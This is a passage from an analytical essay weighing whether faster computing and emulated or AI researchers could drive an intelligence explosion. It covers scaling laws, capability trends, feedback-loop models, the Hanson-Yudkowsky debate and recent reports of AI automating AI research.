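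Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which performance varies as computing raised to some power γ. If computing doubles every T years, performance then doubles every

T / γ

years. Their values of γ range from 0.02 for some weather forecasts to 0.11 for oil exploration, with chess and Go both at 0.05. At γ = 0.05 and a two-year doubling time for computing, performance would double every 40 years. This is still exponential growth, but it is twenty times slower than the growth in computing. The data do not settle which formula is right, since the straight line fits the chess ratings better and the power law fits the Go ratings better.

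The power law is also a doubtful way to describe ratings, because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change γ without changing the predicted result of any game. If performance is instead measured as the odds of beating a fixed opponent, ten times the computing multiplies those odds by 10^(242/400), or about four. That makes γ about 0.6, and the odds double every 3.3 years if computing doubles every two years. Progress in the same chess programs can therefore look linear, very slowly exponential or fairly fast exponential, depending on the scale.

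### Scaling laws

Power laws became central to AI through language models, the systems behind chatbots, which developers first train to predict the next word of a text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that their error followed

L = (C₀/C)^0.05.

L is the loss, which measures how surprising the model finds the words that actually come next. C is the computing used in training, and C₀ is a constant. Halving the loss requires C to grow by

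2^(1/0.05) = 2^20,

which is about 1.05 million. A single doubling of computing lowers the loss by only 3.4%.

These exact numbers are now out of date. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been training models on too little text for their size, and they fitted a different formula with a minimum loss that no amount of computing can remove. A minimum must exist because nobody can predict every word that a person will write. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, still considers scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, though it notes cases in which simple ones break down. Laws of this kind describe only part of how developers now use computing. Developers also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and let them work longer on each question.

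In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the original law shows how little the loss responds to computing, although AI companies had treated it as good news because the loss kept falling predictably. On Kaplan's formula, the computing required grows as the twentieth power of the factor by which the loss is reduced, so cutting the loss to a third would take about 3.5 billion times as much computing. Genewein and colleagues report that computing for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, a rate that would halve the loss in ten years. By their figures, computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and halving the loss through that growth alone would take 34 years.

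Ord is right about the loss, but a small fall in it can make a language model much more useful. This is partly because some of the loss is unavoidable. If a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable, lowering it to 1.8 cuts the total by only 10% but removes two-thirds of the avoidable part. The loss is also an average that includes many easy words, whereas a mathematical proof may depend on a few difficult ones.

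Long tasks increase the effect. Suppose a task has n steps, all of them must be right, and the chance of a mistake at each is ε. The chance of completing the task is then

(1 − ε)^n.

A system with a 1% chance of error per step will complete a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. Cutting the chance of error to 0.1% raises that to 61%, and the longest task the system can complete half the time grows tenfold, from 69 steps to 693. In real work, an error is less likely to ruin the task, because people and AI systems can often notice their mistakes and correct them.

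Chalmers similarly argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person may be fairly small on a broad scale, yet Turing could help to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing of importance. If so, a modest improvement in a mind could matter more than its measured size suggests.

But the calculation about long tasks does not by itself show that intelligence grows in proportion to computing. The length of task a system can handle grows only as fast as its error rate falls. If the error rate fell as slowly as the loss in Kaplan's law, doubling that length would take a million times the computing. AI systems have improved much faster than that, so either small falls in the loss removed a large share of their mistakes, or other kinds of training did.

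### Recent trends in AI

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly involving software, then finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives this length as 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, which is nearly six doublings in 29 months. METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are nearer to four months.

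METR has warned that its latest values are uncertain. In March 2026 it corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%. In May it estimated a task length of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but said its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. It also said its June figures were not robust. The METR data therefore show rapid growth up to early 2026, but not whether it has since sped up or slowed down.

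Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows much of the same progress as a roughly straight line. The index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) by estimating an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each benchmark. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, the best system in September 2026, scored 167. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen faster since April 2024, by about 14 or 15 points a year.

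| System | Released | Task length at 50% success | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | no reliable value | 167 |

The two trends are compatible. The index works much like an Elo rating, in that a system's odds of answering a question correctly depend on the difference between its ability and the question's difficulty. Each additional point on the index therefore multiplies those odds by the same factor. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points while the task length doubled almost six times, or about once every four points. If that ratio held, a gain of 15 points a year would double the task length about every three months, close to METR's estimate of 89 days. Two systems are too few to establish the ratio, but the agreement suggests that METR's exponential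 and Epoch AI's straight line are the same improvement measured on different scales.

Computing and the other inputs to AI grew exponentially throughout this period. Genewein and colleagues combine three of them into what they call effective computing. Each year, computing per dollar grew about 1.5-fold, spending about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Effective computing therefore grew about 11.25-fold a year, which they round down to 10. If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold a year. Measured by task length, AI's abilities have grown almost in proportion to effective computing, which is the best evidence for step 5.

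But this evidence doesn't support a forecast based on hardware, because computing per dollar accounts for only about a sixth of the doublings in effective computing. If only computing per dollar improved, and the relationship between effective computing and task length stayed the same, task length would double about every 1.9 years instead of every four months. This assumes that better chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms are interchangeable, which is only roughly true. Bigger budgets and better algorithms would also do little for an emulation's intelligence, since they would only make the same brain faster, cheaper or more numerous.

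Task length is also an odd scale for intelligence. Someone who can do a two-day job is not obviously twice as intelligent as someone who can do only a one-day job, since the longer job may mainly require patience and good notes. A week of filing takes longer than an hour of difficult mathematics but usually requires less intelligence. Employers may reasonably care more about task length than intelligence, but a forecaster who claims that intelligence is doubling has to explain why task length is the right measure.

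Genewein and colleagues write that exponential growth in effective computing could produce linear or exponential growth in ability, "or anything in-between". AI systems that helped with AI research could speed up progress further. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence on returns to software research inconclusive, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that diminishing returns might prevent an explosion.

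### Brain size and evolution

Brains offer a separate test, since a larger brain has more neurons and synapses to compute with. Yudkowsky gives the correlation between brain size and IQ among people as about 0.3. In a larger 2015 review, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies and found a correlation of 0.24. At that value, brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. A person whose brain is one standard deviation, or roughly 10%, larger than average would be expected to score less than four points above average.

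Even this may overstate the effect of size, because good nutrition in childhood could increase both brain size and IQ. Yudkowsky adds that the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many colleagues considered the cleverest person they had met, did not seem to have an unusually large brain. Elephants and some whales have much larger brains than people. This suggests that a brain's organisation matters more than its size, although nobody can safely extrapolate from differences of 10% to a brain ten or a thousand times as large.

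Yudkowsky nevertheless takes human evolution as encouraging evidence that progress could be rapid. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. He argues that if each step in intelligence had required a large multiple of the hardware, our ancestors' brains would have had to grow a hundredfold or more in about five million years. He also sees no sign in the fossil record that each improvement took evolution much longer than the last, though he admits this is hard to quantify. On Thompson and colleagues' line, a fourfold increase in computing adds about 146 rating points to a chess program, which is a useful gain but far smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and a person.

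He also argues from the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so a species that could think equally well with a smaller brain would normally evolve one and need less food. As our ancestors' brains became more efficient, they grew instead of shrinking. Additional brain tissue must therefore have been worth the energy it used, and better organisation probably made it more valuable. The argument can't establish how large the returns were. Brain growth may have stopped because larger heads made childbirth more dangerous, or because extra intelligence no longer helped people have more surviving children.

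A serious objection is that much of what separates people from chimpanzees may have been a one-time gain. With language and writing, people could accumulate knowledge over many generations, and no single brain could have worked out how to reach the Moon. If most human achievement depends on this, improving an individual brain by the same amount again might bring much less. Yudkowsky replies that such a young species is unlikely to have passed every important threshold already. People still can't copy their skills directly into one another or rewrite how their own brains work. His reply makes further large gains plausible, but one species is too little evidence to tell how many remain or how hard they would be to find.

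The evolutionary argument also gives little support to forecasts based on computing power. Yudkowsky believes that most of the difference between people and chimpanzees came from better algorithms, meaning the way the brain processes information, and not from brain size. If he is right, intelligence rose a great deal while the hardware grew only fourfold, so hardware was a poor guide to intelligence. This is partly why he rejects using Moore's law to predict when AI will arrive, since the value of extra hardware changes whenever the algorithms improve.

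An emulation would begin with the algorithms that evolution produced. Its owners could use spare computing to add neurons, but nobody knows how to connect them to make the mind more intelligent. Evolution changed the wiring of our ancestors' brains as it enlarged them, and tested each change on living animals over millions of years. Cheaper computing alone would not provide the right connections, though Shulman's proposed experiments on emulated brains might find them faster than evolution would.

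## Whether faster minds would speed up their own improvement

The last step of the argument is that if better chips make emulated engineers faster, and faster engineers finish the next chips sooner, the doubling time that forecasters take from the past should get shorter. Good's feedback loop works through intelligence instead of speed, with each machine designing a cleverer successor. Either loop could fade out, run steadily or accelerate, depending on how much extra research each improvement requires and whether everything else that research needs speeds up too.

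### The speed explosion

Chalmers credits the speed version to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected a general theory of problem solving at some point between 1986 and 2035, and self-improving programs five to ten years after it. Yudkowsky condensed the argument into a few lines in *Staring at the Singularity* (1996). Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of engineers' work. When the engineers themselves run on the computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years. They then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total is

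2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

and an infinite number of doublings fits into it. Chalmers adds that if each two years of work also produced a machine 10% more intelligent, intelligence would pass every finite level in the same four years. He accepts that physics would stop the process somewhere. His claim is only that human minds are probably nowhere near the limits.

In 1996 Yudkowsky relied on hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021. His article now carries a notice that it is obsolete, and Chalmers reports that he no longer endorses the estimate or the reasoning from hardware. He did return to the mathematics in 2008, during an online debate with Robin Hanson that their publisher later collected as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Let y be the total time that the researchers have experienced and t the calendar time. If speed grows exponentially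 with the researchers' own time, then in suitable units

dy/dt = e^y,

whose solution is y = −ln(C − t). This becomes infinite at the finite date C. With a doubling every two years of work, and with researchers who move to better chips continuously instead of waiting for each full doubling, C is about 2.9 years away.

Yudkowsky offered this as an illustration and said it was not the least bit realistic. It requires the whole economy, including customers and investors, to run on the chips, and it requires robots that speed up along with the minds. He also supposed that the minds would speed up even if newer chips only added parallel processing, because brains are highly parallel. That is true only until communication between processors limits the simulation's speed.

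Yudkowsky used the example to separate a strong feedback loop from a weak one. Chip engineers already use computers, which Kurzweil took as a case of technology speeding up its own progress. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, the next doubling would take nineteen months instead of eighteen, and that with computers from ten years in the future it would take seventeen. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, hardware six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. He had no data from Intel and invited correction, but his guess about the doubling time is plausible, because computer-aided design has been normal for decades without making that time shrink towards zero.

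If the whole virtual world sped up evenly in such an explosion, the people inside would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. Hutter points out that they could live through an endless future in a finite amount of calendar time outside. Outside observers could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind until they could follow only rough statistics. Neither group would necessarily see intelligence increase.

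Hutter also notes that the people inside could only supply blueprints. Machines in real factories would have to build the computers, and those machines run at the outside world's speed.

### The part of the cycle that thought cannot hasten

Suppose a design cycle takes two years and doubles the speed of the engineers. Suppose that 80% of it is thinking, and that the other 20% is factory construction and physical testing, which faster thinking does not shorten. When the engineers run s times as fast as people, the cycle takes

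1.6/s + 0.4 years.

| Doubling | Engineers' speed at the start | Length, all thought | Total so far | Length, 20% fixed | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 1.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 3rd | 4 | 0.5 years | 3.5 years | 0.8 years | 4 years |
| 4th | 8 | 0.25 years | 3.75 years | 0.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 5th | 16 | 0.125 years | 3.88 years | 0.5 years | 5.1 years |
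| 10th | 512 | 1.4 days | 4 years | 0.403 years | 7.2 years |

Each cycle takes at least 0.4 years, however fast the engineers think. After four years they are eight times as fast as people, whereas without this bottleneck their speed would have become infinite. From then on, their growth approaches an ordinary exponential, with speed doubling every 0.4 years instead of every two. After ten years they would be about 131,000 times as fast as people, compared with 32 times under Moore's law.

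By the tenth cycle, the engineers would experience 0.4 years of building and testing as about 205 years. They would have strong reason to spend that time finding ways to build faster, such as replacing tests with simulations. Yudkowsky suggests that if sensors and robot hands hold up progress, forecasters should use the rate at which those improve instead of the rate for chips.

How much this helps depends on whether the physical part has a minimum length. If engineers could cut it by 10% in every cycle forever, the physical parts of all the cycles would add up to four years, and the whole explosion would take 7.2 years. If it can't fall below some minimum, such as the time a layer of material takes to form on a chip, growth becomes exponential again once the cycle approaches that minimum. Chip production has many such steps, so a minimum seems much more likely, though nobody knows how low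 it is.

Taking only 20% of the cycle as fixed is also generous, since chip factories take years to build. If half of the two-year cycle were fixed, speed could double at most once a year, twice as often as before.

### Harder ideas and the value of r

The speed explosion also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. From the early 1970s to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew about 35% a year, compounded continuously, or a doubling every two years, while research effort grew about 7% a year. By 2014, maintaining the same rate of doubling took about 18 times as many researchers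 as in the early 1970s.

A simple model shows what this implies for a feedback loop. Let A be the level of a technology and R all the research that people have ever put into it, and suppose that

A = c × R^r,

where c is a constant. Doubling R then doubles the technology r times. When effort grows steadily, the accumulated total grows at the same rate, so for chips

r ≈ 35 / 7 = 5.

Now suppose the researchers run on the technology they are improving, so that they do research at a rate proportional to A. For A to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The researchers then work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

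2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, this is less than one, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the researchers keep getting faster.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result if the first takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Slower than exponential |
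| 1 | 1 | A doubling every two years |
| 2 | 0.71 | Explosion within 6.8 years |
| 5 | 0.57 | Explosion within 4.7 years |
| No increase in difficulty | 0.5 | Explosion within 4 years |

Both sides can use the data of Bloom and his colleagues. A sceptic can point out that ideas are getting harder to find. At r = 5, each doubling of chip density takes about 15% more research than the last, so after ten doublings, a fixed number of human researchers would need four times as long for the next one as they did for the first. A believer in the explosion can answer that 15% is very little. If the researchers also became 15% faster with each doubling, the doubling time would stay constant, and any larger gain in speed would shorten it. On these figures, the rising difficulty of chip research would delay the four-year explosion by only about eight months.

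The value of 5 describes what happened when every input to research grew together. Research budgets paid for laboratories and test equipment as well as salaries. Faster minds would speed up only the thinking, and the consequences depend on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of equipment. Economists often assume that it can do so partly, and write the effective research input as

(thinking)^φ × (equipment)^(1−φ),

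with φ between 0 and 1. The condition for acceleration then becomes φ × r > 1. With r at 5, thinking would need a weight of just over a fifth. If thinking can't replace equipment at all, the factory example applies instead, and no value of r produces an explosion. Nobody has run chip research with thousands of times as much thought and the same equipment, so the historical data can't choose between these cases.

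There is also no reason for r to stay at 5. That figure is an average over four decades in which chipmakers had plenty of room to shrink transistors, and r would fall as they approached physical limits. Other technologies have much lower values. Bloom and his colleagues' estimates imply an r of about 0.3 for the productivity of the whole American economy. Emulated researchers could therefore speed up progress in chips while the industries that supply chip factories improved much more slowly.

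### The proportionality thesis and its critics

Good's loop depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that more intelligent designers can build proportionately more intelligent successors. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, on an accepted scale, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. If the gain starts at 10% and halves with each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

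Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he finds the thesis plausible. He suggests that a 10% gain in design ability might produce breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. He sees no reason to think evolution stopped near the maximum possible intelligence. Designers might reach a point where every small change makes a mind worse, but he argues that a mind can vary in so many ways that there is probably some way to improve it. He adds that designers, unlike evolution, can jump to a quite different design instead of taking only small steps.

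His argument could rest on programming ability rather than a single quantity called intelligence, as long as better programmers can write still better programmers. Other abilities would improve too if they were correlated with programming ability, or if better programmers could build systems that had them. This avoids some of the difficulties of measuring intelligence but leaves the size of the gains unknown.

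Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear reaction, though he warns that he doesn't mean the comparison as evidence. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first reactor, built at the University of Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If all had come out at once, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Similarly, the pace of self-improvement depends on both the size of each gain and the delay before it becomes useful. A program that rewrites itself could use the improvement at once, but an emulation that needs a new chip would have to wait for a factory to make it.

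Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the returns would be too small. Felten, in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, first rejects the idea of literally infinite growth, for which he knows of no theoretical basis. His second post on the CITP blog turns to chess, where Elo ratings rose in a straight line despite exponential growth in computing and, by his account, in the performance of algorithms. If designing machines is like playing chess, the growth of intelligence I would follow

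dI/dt = log I,

and after a time T intelligence would stand at roughly T log T. Between T = 10 and T = 100 this grows twentyfold, only twice as much as a straight line.

Felten doesn't claim to know that machine design works like chess, though his knowledge of complexity theory makes him think it likely. His formula also assumes that a designer's rating sets how many units of ability the designer adds each year. If the rating instead set the percentage by which computing grows each year, ratings would grow exponentially and computing faster still, because the rating is proportional to the logarithm of computing. The chess data fit both assumptions and don't show how better designers would affect the rate of progress, because human engineers made all the programs and computers.

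Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, collected several objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). He separates the ability to do a task from the ability to improve at doing it. A program that plays chess better than any person is no better at writing chess programs. He also draws on computational complexity theory. If solving a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a machine a thousand times as fast can increase n by only about 10 in the same time. This limit applies when the answer has to be exact. Chip designers usually accept good approximate answers, which can take much less computation to find, so the limit is less relevant to their work.

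François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on its surroundings. In his view, a brilliant person who grew up without language or books would achieve little, and most of what people can do comes from knowledge their civilisation has built up. He described science as a system that already improves itself, since its discoveries give scientists better tools, and said it still progresses at a roughly steady pace because new bottlenecks appear as old ones disappear.

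Yudkowsky had already given the best reply to the comparison with science, which is that people have used their discoveries to improve tools, schools and institutions, but never to make their brains larger or faster. A feedback loop that included the brain might give higher returns, though history can't show how much higher. Chollet's point about surroundings is also weaker against emulations than against an isolated program, because emulated people would bring their education and could form a society. But his point about bottlenecks still applies to emulations, as the factory example shows.

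Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, concludes that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions without enough support. He objects that Chalmers's examples show at most that small gains in ability have sometimes had large effects, whereas a long explosion needs this to keep happening. He also thinks Chalmers conflates intelligence with skill at design. Chalmers had anticipated part of this, since his argument needs the thesis to hold only for a limited range of systems and a limited number of generations. At 10% a generation, the thesis would still have to hold for 49 generations to produce a hundredfold gain, and nobody has observed even one in which a machine designed a more intelligent successor without people. Thorstad is right that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion. But a lack of evidence that returns stay high isn't evidence that they fall,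 and the value of r for chips shows that they can stay high for decades.

### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In the 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would matter enormously, but disagreed about whether one project could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, a scenario Yudkowsky called "foom".

Hanson used the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team build computer tools to help it build better tools. He saw early what those tools would look like, and in 1968 his team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became much more productive than its rivals, and it lost most of its funding and broke up in the 1970s. Hanson thought the team fell short because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community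 of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that the feedback loop had been too weak, because better tools did not make Engelbart's team fast enough to produce the next improvement. Engelbart was not "running on his own chips", as an emulated engineer would be.

Hanson expected emulations to speed up their own improvement, but through work spread across the economy. Dozens of projects would compete to build the first one, and the winner would probably lead by no more than a year. Engineers would quickly make emulations hundreds or thousands of times cheaper to run, after which further savings would be hard to find. Emulations would work on better chips and emulations, and the economy would settle into a much faster rate of growth.

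Carl Shulman answered with a model of a single project that runs emulations of its own engineers. Let s be the project's knowledge, measured in years of research, h its hardware and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s).

The feedback loop is the same as for chips, except that the hardware is fixed and the software improves. If the emulations' efficiency, e, is proportional to s^r, where s is the total research done so far, progress accelerates when r is above 1. More hardware makes progress faster but doesn't change that condition. Suppose that 5,000 people have worked for ten years to make emulations affordable, and the project then gets enough computers to run five million emulated researchers. In one year they would do a hundred times as much research as the project had done in total. Even without counting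 their own efficiency gains during that year, emulations would become about a hundred times cheaper to run if r = 1, and about ten times cheaper if r = 0.5. The project could therefore make a large leap even if no explosion followed.

The calculation ignores the penalty for having millions of researchers work in parallel, which would make the leap smaller. It also needs a value of r for emulation software, which nobody has. The efficiency gains available to programmers who must still reproduce a particular brain look more like a series of one-time improvements than a long trend, as Hanson expected. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was being inconsistent, because anyone who understood an emulation well enough to make it a thousand times more efficient would understand it well enough to make it more intelligent. His argument is too strong for gains such as storing numbers with fewer bits, which need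 no theory of thought. It is more convincing for gains that require engineers to replace parts of the brain with simpler ones that do the same job.

The two sides also disagreed about economics. Shulman thought that the first project with cheap emulations would get far more research for each dollar than its rivals, as long as it kept its methods secret. Hanson answered that using an emulated engineer costs the project what it could have earned by hiring the engineer out, so owning the engineers gives no special advantage. James Miller, an economist who joined the debate, added that investors would lend to a rival if they expected it to catch up. Hanson's and Miller's arguments are good if rivals can hire the emulations or copy the method soon, but weaker if the secret lasts for a year and the leader's researchers run a hundred times as fast as people, because they would do a century of work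 in that year.

Years later Hanson argued that people too often skip from fast growth to a single runaway machine. In *When Is “Soon”?*, he imagines that the next 300 years bring as much change as the last 100,000. If everything sped up together, he says, the same events would happen closer together, and neighbouring generations could deal with one another much as they do now. The relative speeds of different processes matter more than the overall pace. This fits the factory example, where the trouble comes from one process staying slow while the others accelerate.

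### Evidence from the economy and from AI research

If computers were already speeding up progress, economic statistics ought to show it. William Nordhaus tested this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). In his model, growth takes off only if cheap information can easily replace other inputs, such as labour and materials. If the economy were approaching that point, productivity growth should be speeding up and a growing share of income should be going to capital. Most of his tests came out negative. Productivity growth had been slow, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

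His data end before most of the recent progress in AI. A self-improvement loop inside a few laboratories would also be slow to appear in national statistics, because the laboratories' discoveries would take years to affect the rest of the economy. The tests are better evidence against Kurzweil's claim that computing had long been accelerating technology as a whole than against a loop that has only just begun.

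AI research offers a closer test, since AI systems now do part of it. Software could in principle improve itself without new chips, which would avoid the factory bottleneck. But researchers need computers to run experiments, and the supply of computing may become the new bottleneck. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on staff and computing at leading AI companies. In one version of their model, researchers and computing could easily replace one another, so adding many automated researchers would speed up progress even with a fixed stock of chips. In a second version, which accounted for the growing computing needs of frontier experiments, the two could hardly replace one another, and extra researchers would mostly wait for experiments to finish. The data cover few companies and years, and they don't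 show which version is right.

Estimates of r for software are not decisive either. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found values on both sides of 1, including about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and somewhat more than 1 for computer vision. Each estimate is uncertain enough that the true value could be on the other side of 1.

Anthropic and OpenAI report rapid automation of their own work. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research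 intern" that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

These figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. They measure the share of work AI does, not how much sooner the research is finished. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because people have to supervise the work AI does. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people still had to step in during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

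Independent evidence shows a similar gap between activity and results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. Two cases prove little, and newer systems may do better, but these cases suggest that judging which results are worth having is harder to automate than writing the code.

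Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback "not currently strong enough" for an explosion. Both statements can be true, because AI can speed up the research that improves it while the gains from each round remain too small to sustain the next, as in a reactor with k below 1. This could change, given how quickly Anthropic's figure rose between February and August, but automating a larger share of the work would not be enough by itself if experiments became the bottleneck.

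Unlike these AI systems, an emulated researcher would have the judgement of the person it came from, so a laboratory of fast emulations would not have to wait for human supervisors. It would still have to wait for experiments and new chips. If the emulations' own speed also depended on those chips, they could run faster without waiting only by making the programs that ran them more efficient.
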